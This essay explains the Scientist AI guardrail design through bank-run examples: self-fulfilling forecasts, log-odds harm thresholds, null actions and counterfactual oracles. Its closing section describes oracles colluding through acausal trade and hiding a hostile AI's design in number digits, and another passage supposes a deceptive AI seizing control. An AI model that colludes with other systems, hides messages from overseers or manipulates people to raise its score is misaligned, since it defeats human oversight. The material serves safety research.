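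Any question may have a released answer, and people may want to ask about any released answer, so a definition covering both could become circular. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by building the language in layers. The bottom layer contains ordinary statements about banks, weather and so on. Each of the infinitely many layers above it adds statements about the released answers to questions from the layer below. A statement can refer only to answers from lower layers, so no statement can be about the answer to a question about itself.

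The layers matter for the consistency test. "Will the bank fail?" is one question. "Will the bank fail if the released answer to the first question is 2/3?" is another, higher up, and any answer released to it is a separate variable. (Strictly, the language so defined has no expression for do(...) at all. The paper sketches how to add one and leaves the work for later.)

The design also sorts the variables into past and future. The past contains the records in the dataset, the candidate causal models, and anything that could have caused a record under any of those models. Everything else is future, including all released answers. If fraud at the bank could have influenced what its chairman said on the record, the fraud belongs to the past, while next week's withdrawals belong to the future. Requirement 3.28 in the paper lets do(released answer = q) change only the Predictor's beliefs about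 the future. Setting the released answer to 0.9 should therefore raise the Predictor's probability of heavy withdrawals but not of fraud. The requirement also stops any training signal from passing back through a released answer into the Predictor.

The split between past and future is only a minimum requirement. Suppose a fraud began after the dataset closed but before the announcement. The fraud counts as a future variable, so the split alone would let the Predictor change its belief in the fraud when it supposes the announcement is made, though the announcement cannot have caused the fraud. The broader requirement that the Predictor treat the announcement as an intervention rules this out, because an intervention changes only what the announcement causes.

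The Predictor also needs every future event to work by a mechanism that produced some event in the past. Otherwise it could not know the effect of a figure that nobody has ever announced. Depositors, for example, would have to react to a Scientist AI by the same mechanism that governed their reactions to, say, credit ratings. This assumption is hardly controversial for physics, but it is bolder for the public's response to a new kind of forecaster, since nobody yet knows how much people will trust it.

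### A system that takes its own output as evidence

Bengio and colleagues took the idea of treating outputs as interventions from Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021). *Shaking the foundations* showed what goes wrong without it. In the paper's smallest example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained on records of the expert correctly learns that the opened box contains the prize.

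Now the model has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own pick as it would treat the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, and it would have done the same for box 2 had it picked that box. If it treats the pick as an intervention, its probabilities for the boxes don't change, and it correctly gives itself an even chance of finding the prize.

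The second example has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert pulls the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. In two of three sample runs of 20 pulls, a model that conditioned on its own pulls settled mostly on a wrong machine. A model that treated its pulls as interventions was pulling the best machine almost every time by the end of all three runs.

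Three runs are only an illustration, but arithmetic explains them. If the model mistakes its own pull for the expert's, each pull multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, compared with any other, by six. A pull that pays nothing should divide those odds by three. Together, the two effects double the odds after a losing pull, so the more the model loses on a machine, the more confident it becomes that the machine is the best. A Predictor that conditioned on its own hypothetical answer of 0.9 would make the same mistake about the bank, raising its estimate of the bank's chance of failure from 0.4 to 0.78 before any depositor had reacted.

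Probabilities alone don't determine the effect of an intervention. Suppose somebody places the prize only after the choice, and always in the chosen box. The records would look the same, but choosing box 1 would cause the prize to be there, so certainty would be correct. A model can distinguish the two games only if it represents what causes what.

Records of past warnings about banks have this ambiguity too. In a hypothetical case, a rating agency warns about 80 percent of fraudulent banks and 10 percent of honest ones, and depositors ignore the warnings. About 78 percent of the banks with a warning fail, compared with 26 percent of the others, because of the fraud. A Predictor that treated this difference as the effect of a warning would estimate that effect at 52 percentage points, when it is zero.

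More records of the same kind would not help. Ortega and colleagues point out that even a dataset containing every possible sequence of events leaves the problem in place if the expert's reasons are missing. A model needs hypotheses about those reasons, and in 2021 the researchers did not know how to build them into this kind of training. The Scientist AI design has a place for them in its candidate causal models and in the statements that the Explainer proposes, which is an advantage over a model that only continues sequences. Still, the curve f would only be as good as the system's account of why earlier forecasters gave the answers they did.

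### One correct answer, three, or none

For each supposed announcement q, the prior and the dataset determine a single correct probability, provided they don't rule out the question's premises. The question already supplies q, so the Predictor has no equation to solve. The scaffold has to solve one when it looks for a q to which the Predictor replies with q itself. Bengio and colleagues have moved the circularity out of a trained network and into ordinary code, where people can at least read how q is chosen.

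For the original bank, the scaffold tests 0.6 and gets 0.64, so 0.6 is too low, then tests 0.7 and gets 0.68, so 0.7 is too high. Halving the interval between them ten times locates 2/3 to within about 0.0001.

The search magnifies errors in the Predictor's replies. If they are all 0.03 too high, the scaffold solves q = 0.43 + 0.4q and releases about 0.717, which is 0.05 above the correct answer. In general, the search multiplies the error by 1/(1 − s), where s is the slope of the curve. With a slope of 0.9, the same bias would shift the released figure by 0.3.

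A second bank has nervous depositors who watch each other. Its chance of failure is 0.1 for any announcement up to 0.3, then rises in a straight line to 0.9 at an announcement of 0.7, and stays there. On the sloping part the curve is

f(q) = 2q − 0.5

and it meets q at 0.5. The flat parts give two more solutions, 0.1 and 0.9. All three figures would be correct if the regulator published them, with 10, 50 or 90 failures per hundred such banks.

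Which of these the scaffold finds depends on how it searches. Repeated correction starting from 0.55 gives 0.6, then 0.7, then 0.9. Starting from 0.45, it ends at 0.1. Repeated correction finds 0.5 only by starting there, because the slope of 2 doubles any deviation. A scaffold that asks about a grid of figures and looks for places where the reply changes from too low to too high, or back, will find all three.

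Finally, suppose an event happens only if the announced probability, q, is below 0.5. Announcing 0.3 makes the event certain and announcing 0.8 makes it impossible, so no figure is correct. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold release a figure that approximately minimises the gap between the announcement and the Predictor's reply. If q is below 0.5, the reply is 1 and the gap is 1 − q, which is more than 0.5. Otherwise the reply is 0 and the gap is q. The smallest gap is therefore 0.5, at an announcement of 0.5, and the event does not happen.

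Changing one detail shows that this fallback isn't neutral. If the event happens when the announcement is *at or below* one half, the smallest gap is again 0.5, at the same announcement, but now the event is certain. In both versions, the rule of minimising the gap determines whether the event happens, regardless of whether anyone wants it to. When the gap is that large, it would surely be better to release no probability and tell the user how the event depends on the announcement.

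### When a solution must exist

Economists debated this problem long before AI predictors existed. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern claimed that correct public forecasts of the economy were impossible because publishing them changes what people do. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani answered him in *The Predictability of Social Events* with a study of prices, and Herbert Simon did so with a study of election forecasts. Both papers concluded that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds to the forecast continuously, without jumps.

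Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, illustrate the argument with a square that has the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge, without leaving the square or lifting the pencil, must touch this diagonal, and the point where it does is a consistent prediction. The theorem does not apply to the event that happens only if the announced probability is below 0.5, because its line jumps from the top of the square to the bottom at 0.5.

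Researchers disagree about how often real reactions jump. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some authors find continuous reactions so unlike social life that they think the 1954 result rarely applies. Much probably depends on who is reacting. Ten thousand depositors who each react at a different threshold produce a nearly smooth curve, while the central bank produces a jump by stepping in at one half. Officials with written cut-offs are also likely to use a Scientist AI, so cases without a solution may be more common than the large number of depositors would suggest.

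Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a different obstacle in a model of trade under uncertainty. A statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data, even in economies that are otherwise well behaved. This is a difficulty for a system meant to learn from nearly all kinds of data.

A forecaster also may not be able to find a solution that exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that the forecaster in the 1954 model has to know the whole reaction, including how far people believe the forecast. If the original bank's depositors react only half as strongly as the Predictor expects, the curve is 0.4 + 0.2q and the correct announcement is 0.5. But the scaffold would release 2/3, and the true chance of failure would be 0.53. Trust also changes as people see forecasts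 succeed or fail, so an accurate curve may become inaccurate within months.

Palacio-Vera's own model distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers avoiding a traffic jam might, from people who do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run. Among the second group, a fully trusted forecaster can publish a correct prediction even when no correct private prediction is possible. The forecaster is limited by its credibility. For bank runs, then, the problem is more likely to be that there are several correct answers than that there are none, and the forecaster's choice decides which one comes true.

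*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removes the need for continuity by letting the forecaster announce figures at random. Perdomo proved that an algorithm can learn suitable random forecasts from the observed results alone, even if the curve is unknown and jumps sharply. These forecasts are calibrated, meaning that they match outcomes on average, both overall and under a chosen set of further checks. For the event with no solution, the forecaster might toss a coin and announce either 0.49 or 0.5. The event then happens half the time, which is close to the average forecast of 0.495.

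This is little help to anyone who hears a particular announcement. The event always follows 0.49 and never follows 0.5, and a critic who looks at those two groups of forecasts separately will notice. Random forecasts pass checks that vary smoothly with the announced figure, but this critic's check jumps at the same point as the event. Perdomo also proved that forecasts can match outcomes perfectly yet explain none of the variation in them, with an expected error as large as any alternative forecaster's. The middle solution for the second bank is similar. An announcement of 0.5 is exactly right, but its expected squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for either of the other two solutions.

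### Choosing between correct answers

When several figures are consistent, somebody has to choose one, and for the second bank that choice can change the number of failures by up to 80 per hundred. Bengio and colleagues require every such choice in the scaffold to follow explicit, audited criteria. The criteria they accept include how well an answer satisfies the consistency equation, performance on fixed test data, and the Predictor's own estimate of harm. The scaffold may prefer the consistent figure with the lowest predicted probability of a named harmful event, so it would release 0.1 if that event is bank failure.

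In a footnote, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the choice could instead be made without considering consequences, for example by taking the prediction that commits the least about the future. A natural reading of this is the probability closest to even odds, which here is 0.5.

| Way of choosing for the second bank | Released figure | Failures per hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest predicted chance of failure | 0.1 | 10 |
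| Least commitment about the future | 0.5 | 50 |
| Lowest expected squared error | 0.1 or 0.9 (a tie) | 10 or 90 |
| Repeated correction from 0.55 | 0.9 | 90 |

The blind rule leads to 40 more failures per hundred than the safety rule. It doesn't choose an answer *because of* its effects, but those effects still reach the depositors. It also doesn't settle which answer to give for the bank in which only 0.1 and 0.9 are correct, since both are equally far from even odds.

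The obvious objection to the safety rule is that it steers events. The scaffold releases 0.1 because of the effects this will have, and the design tries to keep the Predictor from choosing answers that way. Bengio and colleagues do not deny that this is a kind of agency, but they argue that it is now explicit: developers have written down the goal, auditors can inspect it, and the Predictor does not pursue it. The rule can also choose only among figures that would still match the Predictor's estimate after their release, so it cannot release a reassuring but false figure.

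That defence works well when there are two or three solutions but less well when there are many. One of their examples, which they use to study training, has a marker that moves one step left or right along a line. The chance of a step to the right equals the announced probability, but never falls below 1/4 or rises above 3/4. Every announcement from 1/4 to 3/4 is therefore correct. Over 100 steps, a scaffold that always released 3/4 would move the marker about 50 places to the right, and one that always released 1/4 would move it about 50 to the left. In a world like that, requiring the scaffold to choose among correct answers hardly limits what it can do, so all of the safety has to come from the written goal.

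Past results would not reveal a bad choice either. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable predictions to echo chambers, because the data that such predictions produce never contradict them. A regulator who had published 0.9 for years would have records showing that 90 percent of such banks failed. The records would not show that 0.1 was also a stable prediction, so an auditor would need to see the whole curve as well as the published figures.

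The safety rule also depends on the Predictor's harm estimates and on a list of harms that someone has to choose. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of harmful event a normative decision for people to make, and accept that getting it right is very difficult. Most people would agree on preventing a bank run, but they would disagree about who should win an election when a forecast has two consistent answers, each of which elects a different candidate. Passing an audit would not make it more acceptable for a written rule to pick the "safer" winner. In that case, it seems better to give the user the full set of consistent figures or to withhold the forecast.

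On balance, the safety rule is better than leaving the choice to accidents of training, as long as nobody calls the whole system disinterested. Even if training succeeds in making the Predictor disinterested, the code that decides what people hear is not.

### Two definitions of the released figure

The paper is inconsistent about which figure the scaffold releases. In Definition 5.9, which defines the harm of a release compared with silence, q is an exact or approximate solution of the consistency equation. In Definition 5.11, which describes the Predictor with its guardrail, q is Q(y | x), the Predictor's estimate for the question as asked, with no assumption about the release.

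The two definitions give the same answer for an eclipse. They usually give different answers for the original bank, because the plain question doesn't specify what will be announced and the Predictor has to average over what it expects the scaffold to do. Suppose it considers silence and an announcement of 2/3 equally likely, and the bank fails with probability 0.4 after silence and 2/3 after the announcement. The plain estimate is then about 0.53. If the scaffold releases that estimate, the true chance of failure is 0.61, so the estimate is 8 percentage points too low. The two definitions agree for the bank only if the Predictor already expects a release of 2/3, or happens to arrive at that figure some other way.

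The guardrail can check either figure before it is released, so the error affects accuracy more than harm. Here the less accurate figure causes less harm, with about 21 extra failures per hundred compared with giving no answer, against 27 for the consistent figure. But the paper's main safety theorem covers the system in Definition 5.11, so a developer who built a scaffold to search for consistent answers would have to check separately that the theorem's conditions held for it.

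The most likely explanation is loose notation, since the paper makes clear elsewhere that the scaffold is meant to look for consistent answers. But taken literally, Definition 5.11 would undo part of the design. Once the Predictor had learned that the scaffold publishes its plain estimates, those estimates would have to be consistent to be accurate. For the second bank, whether the answer was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 would then depend on the trained network, not on a written rule.

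### Checking the supposed answers

All of this relies on the Predictor's answers to questions about announcements that mostly never happen. Fornasiere and colleagues call accurate evaluation of these questions an open problem, and the formal paper by Bengio and colleagues contains no experiments. The formal paper suggests that developers could train the Predictor on practice questions containing do(...), generated from small causal models. They could also set up toy situations in which a prediction affects the outcome and add the results to the dataset.

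Ortega and colleagues advise treating an event and its intervened version as different symbols. Three yes-or-no events then have 64 possible histories instead of 8, and a network has to learn the right response to interventions as well as to observations. The language models that reasoned poorly from false premises are a discouraging precedent. A supposed announcement is an easier case, though, because it concerns something that has not happened yet and contradicts nothing in the record.

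The effect of the announcement can in principle be tested directly, because the operator has complete control over what is published. If the operator picks the published figure at random, the state of the accounts cannot have influenced it, so the announcement must have caused any difference that follows. For the original bank, publishing 0.2 or 0.8 at random would produce failure rates of 48 and 72 percent respectively. Measuring that difference with a standard error of five percentage points would require about 180 banks for each figure, and no regulator would agree to the experiment.

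Road traffic would be a more sensible place to start. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give it as an example of self-defeating prediction, because drivers switch to a route when they hear that it is clear. A navigation service that covers hundreds of roads could vary its forecasts slightly and compare the results with a Predictor's curves within days. Good results would show that the method can work where reactions are frequent and mild. They would be much weaker evidence about bank runs, which are rare and may involve reactions to a forecast that have never been recorded.

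## 2025–2026: What should happen in place of the answer

To decide whether an answer would do harm, the scaffold has to compare a world where people hear it with one where they don't. In the world without the answer, the regulator is still waiting for a reply and may get nothing, a stock message or a refusal. The null action is whatever happens in place of the answer, and the bank's chance of failure depends on which null action the question specifies.

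In the 2026 design, the scaffold releases either a number or the symbol "noprediction", which Bengio and colleagues define to mean that the system releases no prediction for that question. This definition does not determine what readers see instead or what they conclude from it.

### Five ways to have no answer

The 2025 design's main suggestion was to suppose that somebody deletes the answer at once. If nobody outside the regulator's office knows about the question, depositors have nothing to react to, and the original bank's chance of failure is 0.4. But the regulator knows that it asked, and may suspect a fault, ask again or inspect the bank.

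The system could instead send a fixed default, such as a blank page or a standard number. If the default is 0.05 and depositors mistake it for a forecast, the chance of failure is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.42. That does little harm to the bank, but the regulator may take a fragile bank off its inspection list. If readers can recognise the default, this problem disappears, but they may treat it as a refusal.

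The 2025 design also allowed for a safety measure planned in advance. For example, the central bank might lend the bank money whenever an answer is missing. If the loan would lower the chance of failure to 0.2, then 0.2 is the correct answer to the no-influence question, but a reader who forgets that this figure assumes a loan may conclude that the bank doesn't need one.

An open refusal itself conveys information. Depositors who hear that the system declined to give a figure will wonder why, and some will withdraw their money. Suppose this raises the bank's chance of failure to 0.5.

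Finally, the question could assume that nobody ever asked the system. This changes events further back, because the regulator had a reason to ask, perhaps a worrying letter from an employee of the bank. The imagined world could be one without the letter, in which case the bank is probably sound. It could also be one where the letter arrived and the regulator sent inspectors instead, who made the bank raise more money and so reduced its chance of failure to 0.3. A user who chooses this null action has to specify which world they mean.

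### Learning of a deletion and stipulating one

Even a simple deletion can be evidence about the world. Suppose the regulator's office deletes one answer in 1,000 at random. It also deletes every pending answer in an emergency, such as an attack on the payment system, and emergencies occur in one case in 10,000. Among ten million cases, there are 1,000 emergencies, all with deleted answers, and about 10,000 random deletions. Someone who learns that an answer is missing should raise their estimate of the chance of an emergency from 0.01 percent to about 9 percent.

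If the bank is certain to fail in an emergency, a system that conditions on the deletion gives it a 0.45 chance of failure instead of 0.40. The error would be much larger without the random deletions, because answers would then be missing only in emergencies. A system that treats the deletion as an intervention leaves the chance of an emergency at 0.01 percent and answers 0.40.

For models that can only condition on observations, *Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes that people commit in advance to ignoring the predictor whenever a random number generator produces a certain number. Users then condition the model on that number having come up. Conditioning directly on people having ignored a powerful predictor could distort the prediction, because people rarely do that. The model might infer that something strange had happened, perhaps that a deceptive AI had already taken control, and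 then predict what that AI would write.

In the emergency example, this means conditioning on the random draw instead of the missing answer. The draw is unrelated to attacks on the payment system, so the chance of an emergency stays at 0.01 percent. The method resembles the counterfactual oracle's erasures, but nobody has to wait for the number to come up before asking.

This works only if the model treats the generator as random. For example, the model might start with a 1 in 100,000 chance that a hostile AI controls the generator and would always produce the "ignore" number. If that number normally comes up once in 1,000 draws, seeing it raises the chance of hostile control to about 1 percent. If it normally comes up once in a million draws, the chance rises to about 91 percent. It is therefore safer to suppose a common number than a rare one, though committing to a common number means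 losing more answers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also warns that people in the imagined world might take a very unlikely draw as a sign that they are in a simulation, and behave differently.

Intervening on the answer avoids the problem with the generator, because the Predictor then infers nothing about why the answer is missing. But people in the imagined world can still wonder why. A regulator who knows about the emergency rule and finds an answer missing will think there is a 9 percent chance of an emergency, and may alert the central bank. An accurate Predictor has to include that mistaken alert in its forecast. For the missing answer to cause no alarm, the question must also stipulate that nobody notices the deletion, or that everyone knows it was random.

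### The guardrail's comparison

Bengio and colleagues put the guardrail's comparison into a formula. The risk that releasing an answer adds is

logit Q(H | c, do(released answer = q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(released answer = noprediction))

Here H is the harmful event the designers have named, and c is the question's context, which may include earlier questions. The logit, or log-odds, of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The guardrail treats a negative difference as zero. If the difference reaches a threshold, α, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead of q.

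For the original bank, q is the consistent answer, 2/3, which has log-odds of 0.69. The null action determines what to subtract:

| In place of the answer | Chance of failure without the answer | Log-odds added by releasing 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret deletion | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| Default of 0.05, taken for a forecast | 0.42 | 1.02 |
| Emergency loan | 0.20 | 2.08 |
| Open refusal | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| No question, and an inspection instead | 0.30 | 1.54 |

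With a threshold of 0.9, the guardrail permits the answer only when the alternative is an open refusal. The bank still fails two times in three after the announcement, but the answer passes because the refusal would also have caused a run. The guardrail therefore permits more harmful answers when a refusal would frighten people more.

Log-odds have an advantage when the harm is rare. A threshold of 0.9 lets an answer multiply the odds of harm by up to about 2.5. The bank's chance of failure could then rise from 0.40 to 0.62, but the chance of a one-in-a-million catastrophe could rise only to about 2.5 in a million. A rule that allowed increases of up to ten percentage points would let the same catastrophe become 100,000 times as likely.

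Part of this advantage depends on the limits Bengio and colleagues set on probabilities. They replace probabilities very close to 0 or 1 with these fixed limits before taking log-odds, to avoid infinite values. If the lower limit were 0.001, a rise from one in a million to one in 2,000 would count as no change. The lower limit therefore has to be well below the smallest risk that matters.

LawZero illustrates the guardrail with a user who asks whether certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55 percent chance of working. The guardrail estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system returns "noprediction". LawZero treats 30 percent as clearly too high but doesn't give the risk if the system withholds its answer, which the formula also needs. If that risk is 1 percent, releasing the answer raises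 the log-odds of harm by 3.75, and a threshold of 0.9 blocks it. If the user is already well on the way to making the toxin and the risk without the answer is 25 percent, the increase is only 0.25, and the same threshold allows the answer. Most people would still want the system to refuse, so a harm this serious needs a much lower threshold than a bank failure does.

A limit on the total risk would avoid the need to choose a null action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) considers a guardrail of this kind, which estimates a bound on the probability that an AI's action would violate a safety specification. A limit of 0.6 would block the announcement of 2/3 whatever the alternative. But it would also block every answer about a bank that has a 0.7 chance of failure no matter what anyone publishes, including answers that could help its customers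 prepare. Comparing answers with silence works better for that bank, because it correctly shows that an answer adds nothing to the risk.

### What a refusal reveals

How alarming a refusal is depends partly on the guardrail. Suppose one bank in ten is as fragile as the original one, and the system withholds its answers for all the fragile banks and, because of technical faults, for 2 percent of the sound ones. A depositor who knows this and sees a refusal should raise their estimate of the chance that the bank is fragile from 10 percent to about 85 percent.

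If that inference is what raises the chance of failure to 0.5, neither withholding nor releasing answers about fragile banks is a stable policy for the guardrail. While it withholds them, a refusal alarms depositors, so releasing the answer 2/3 adds 0.69, which is below the threshold of 0.9, and the guardrail allows it. Once the system regularly releases such answers, a refusal usually means a technical fault, and depositors ignore it. The chance of failure after a refusal then falls back to 0.4, so releasing 2/3 adds 1.10, and the guardrail blocks it again. The same happens with any threshold between 0.69 and 1.10.

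Treating "noprediction" as an intervention stops the Predictor from inferring from a refusal that the bank is fragile, but depositors still make that inference. One remedy is to refuse some questions about sound banks at random. If the system also withheld 30 percent of those answers, a refusal would raise the chance that a bank is fragile to only 27 percent, but users would lose harmless answers. Keeping the questions confidential, where possible, would preserve more of those answers, since depositors cannot react to a refusal they never hear about.

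### When silence is the dangerous choice

Bengio and colleagues say their formula applies only when withholding an answer is the cautious option and results in inaction. They say the threshold needs separate analysis if withholding an answer carries its own risks. When the guardrail judges a proposed action, the system needs a cautious default action to fall back on.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a question for the guardrail that shows why: will steering left stop a vehicle from hitting a child who is crossing the road? If the vehicle gets no answer and drives on, the chance of injury might be 0.90. Suppose an answer would make it swerve into oncoming traffic, with a 0.92 chance of injury. The answer adds only 0.25 to the log-odds of injury compared with driving on, so a threshold of 0.9 permits it.

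If the default is to brake, with a 0.05 chance of injury, the guardrail blocks the swerve by a wide margin. It also blocks a better manoeuvre with a 0.3 chance of injury, which adds 2.1. The vehicle then brakes, the safest of these choices. The formula is the same in both cases, but engineers make most of the safety decision when they choose the default.

The guardrail cannot detect a bad default by itself, because "noprediction" is defined as adding zero risk. A bridge-monitoring system might return "noprediction", perhaps because of a fault, for a bridge close to collapse, and the formula would record no added harm. Where people rely on warnings, designers would need a separate check for harm caused by missing warnings.

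### One answer or all of them

The guardrail's formula changes one answer at a time and leaves the rules for releasing all the others unchanged. For the system as a whole, Bengio and colleagues compare the risk of harm when the guarded system runs normally with the risk when it returns "noprediction" to every question. A separate limit, A_safe, applies to that total.

The two comparisons can give very different results. Suppose the regulator asks on the same morning whether the bank will fail and whether its shares will collapse, and publishing either answer would start the same run. If the system is going to release the answer about the shares anyway, the chance of failure is 2/3 whether or not it also releases the answer about failure, so that answer adds zero risk. The same reasoning applies to the answer about the shares, so the system releases both. Compared with silence on both questions,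 the two answers together add 1.10.

Small effects can also accumulate when answers don't overlap. Twenty answers that each add 0.1 to the log-odds would all pass a threshold of 0.9. If their effects add up, together they raise the bank's chance of failure from 0.40 to 0.83. The comparison for the twentieth answer leaves out the damage from the other 19, because the world in which the system withholds that answer already includes their effects.

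Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many releases that are acceptable on their own could combine into a larger effect. Their safety argument therefore assumes that the whole series stays within A_safe, which the guardrail's rule for single answers does not guarantee, even with a perfect Predictor. For a limited period of use, they suggest dividing the total allowed risk among the releases or keeping a running risk budget. With a total of 0.9, an equal division among 20 answers would allow 0.045 each and block them all. A running budget would release nine and withhold the rest, so trivial questions could use up the budget before important ones are asked. Both methods require showing how the effects of single answers combine, which Bengio and colleagues leave to the developers of an actual system.

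### Baselines from research on side effects

Researchers training AI agents to avoid unnecessary damage had similar difficulties several years earlier. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtracted a penalty from an agent's reward based on how far the world had moved from a baseline. They compared three baselines in small simulated worlds.

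One baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. In a simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi changes the world irreversibly, so an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. A guardrail that compared the bank with its condition on the day the question was asked would make a related mistake, because it would attribute withdrawals to the answer even when they were already coming.

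The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had never done anything. Using this baseline removes the agent's reason to interfere with the customer but creates another problem, called offsetting. For example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In the baseline world the vase breaks, so the agent keeps receiving a penalty for as long as the vase is intact. It therefore collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt. The guardrail should not have this particular incentive, because it counts only increases in harm. An answer that saves a bank receives no penalty that the bank's later failure could remove.

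*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced stepwise inaction to prevent offsetting. This method compares the agent's action at each step with doing nothing, so the agent is penalized only once for each effect and receives no penalty for doing nothing. The guardrail's test of a single answer has much the same structure, while the comparison with total silence resembles the inaction baseline.

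Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues correct this by comparing two imagined futures, one with the action and one without, in which the agent does nothing further. A guardrail also needs to account for delayed effects. If H is the bank's failure within a week, an announcement that causes the bank to fail in three weeks will look harmless.

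The same correction would help with the regulator's two questions. The scaffold could take them one at a time and assume no answer would be published to any question it had not yet decided. Publishing the answer about failure would then add 1.10, because the scaffold would no longer assume that the answer about the shares would start the run anyway. The guardrail would block the answer about failure, and then block the answer about the shares for the same reason. Twenty small effects could still add up, since each would pass the guardrail by itself.

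*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) penalizes actions that change how well an agent could pursue a range of other goals, compared with a baseline action that the designers choose. Earlier versions fixed the weight of this penalty in advance. The new method adjusts the weight, and so the system's caution, as results come in. It guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

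A guardrail could adjust its threshold in a similar way, which might catch accumulating harm that the single-answer test misses. This adjustment would work best for frequent, modest harms, such as traffic jams after a road forecast. A long-run rate offers much less protection against a catastrophe that might happen only once. Designers would also still have to choose what the system does when it gives no answer.

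## 2019–2026: Copies, earlier versions and other AIs in the imagined world

Deleting one forecaster's answer leaves every other forecaster in place. Suppose two regulators each run a copy of the same system and ask it whether the original bank will fail. Each copy has to suppose that somebody deletes its own answer while depositors still hear the other copy's. If that other answer is r, the chance of failure in the imagined world is 0.4 + 0.4r. But the copies are identical and have the same question, so r equals the first copy's own answer, q, and each copy has to solve

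q = 0.4 + 0.4q

The solution is 2/3, exactly what a lone forecaster arrives at when it takes full account of its own influence. The no-influence query should have given 0.4. (Two different forecasters that predict each other correctly also end up at 2/3, because no other pair of answers fits both of their equations.)

Depositors may also divide their attention among the copies' announcements. Suppose there are N copies, each announcement has 1/N of the total effect, and a deleted announcement has no effect. A copy that computes its answer as if that answer were deleted then solves q = 0.4 + 0.4q(N − 1)/N.

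| Copies | Answer to the no-influence query | True chance of failure once all publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

With more copies, the answer becomes a better forecast of what will happen but a worse guide to how the bank would do if nobody published anything, which is what a central bank wants to know from a warning.

The erasure scheme has the same weakness, even if the systems never reason about each other. A commenter on an AI safety forum described the problem using rival groups that each build an oracle to forecast the stock market. Suppose two counterfactual oracles, which learn only from their erased answers, use separate random devices that each erase 1 percent of answers. In 99 of every 100 months that the first oracle learns from, depositors have read the second one's forecast. If both oracles start by forecasting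 a 0.4 chance of failure, the failure rate in each oracle's records is about 0.56, and both forecasts climb to about 0.66. A single random device shared by all the oracles would prevent this by erasing all their answers in the same months, but competing firms would have to agree to use it.

### Oracles that reward each other

So far each copy has treated the other's answer as a fact about the world. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls an oracle causal if it considers only what its prediction causes and treats everything else as fixed. An acausal oracle accounts for any dependence between its prediction and the world, including the fact that an identical copy will give the same answer.

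This difference is large in the bank example. Squared error for a published forecast is lowest when the forecast is 1, because the resulting run makes failure more predictable. A causal counterfactual oracle cannot exploit this, since it gets no reward when people read its answer. An acausal one can reason that if it answers 1, its copy will too, and that depositors will read the copy's answer in most of the months that count towards its own score. Its expected error is then 0.200, compared with 0.222 for an answer of 2/3. Both copies therefore announce certain failure, and the run that each one starts lowers the other's expected error. Developers could get the same result from oracles that don't reason this way if they ran each candidate network at many regulators and kept the one with the best score on erased answers.

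In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, who had helped to devise the counterfactual oracle, described a more dangerous bargain between two oracles. Each can give an honest message or a manipulative one that contains the hidden design of a hostile AI, perhaps in the last digits of a number. If people read the first oracle's manipulative message and erase the second's, they build the AI. The AI then takes control of whatever the second oracle's score depends on and makes that oracle's manipulative message score as the best answer. The second oracle's message does the same for the first. Neither oracle is scored when people read its own message, so it loses nothing by helping the other in that case. This is an example of acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate cooperate because each expects the other to reason as it does.

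A manipulative message lowers an oracle's score only when both messages are erased. If 1 percent of messages are erased, this happens in one of every hundred cases in which the oracle is scored. The bargain therefore raises the oracle's average score if the average gain per case in the other 99 is more than 1/99 of the loss in that one.

Armstrong showed that making one's own oracle causal is not enough to prevent manipulation. If the other oracle is already committed to the manipulative message, a causal oracle predicts that a future AI will reward it for a matching message, so it gives one. Building only one oracle also fails if it predicts that others may exist.

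In his remedy, the oracle first works out what everyone else would do if it and anything that computes the same way gave a fixed default, such as a blank message. It then chooses its real answer, taking that behaviour as given. Nobody has a reason to bargain with an oracle that sends a blank message, so the trade doesn't happen. The method also solves the problem of the two identical bank forecasters, because each calculates its answer as if its copy gave a blank, and answers 0.4.

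It works less well with a forecaster of another design. If Armstrong's oracle left its answer blank, such a forecaster would answer 0.4, so the oracle would take that figure as given and answer 0.56. A forecaster that could follow this reasoning would actually announce 0.624. Armstrong accepted that the oracle would hold false beliefs about the world so that it would refuse every deal. He also warned that an oracle built this way would tend to design successors without the rule, and that one unsure which oracle it was might look for a policy that suited all its copies, even if it reasoned causally.

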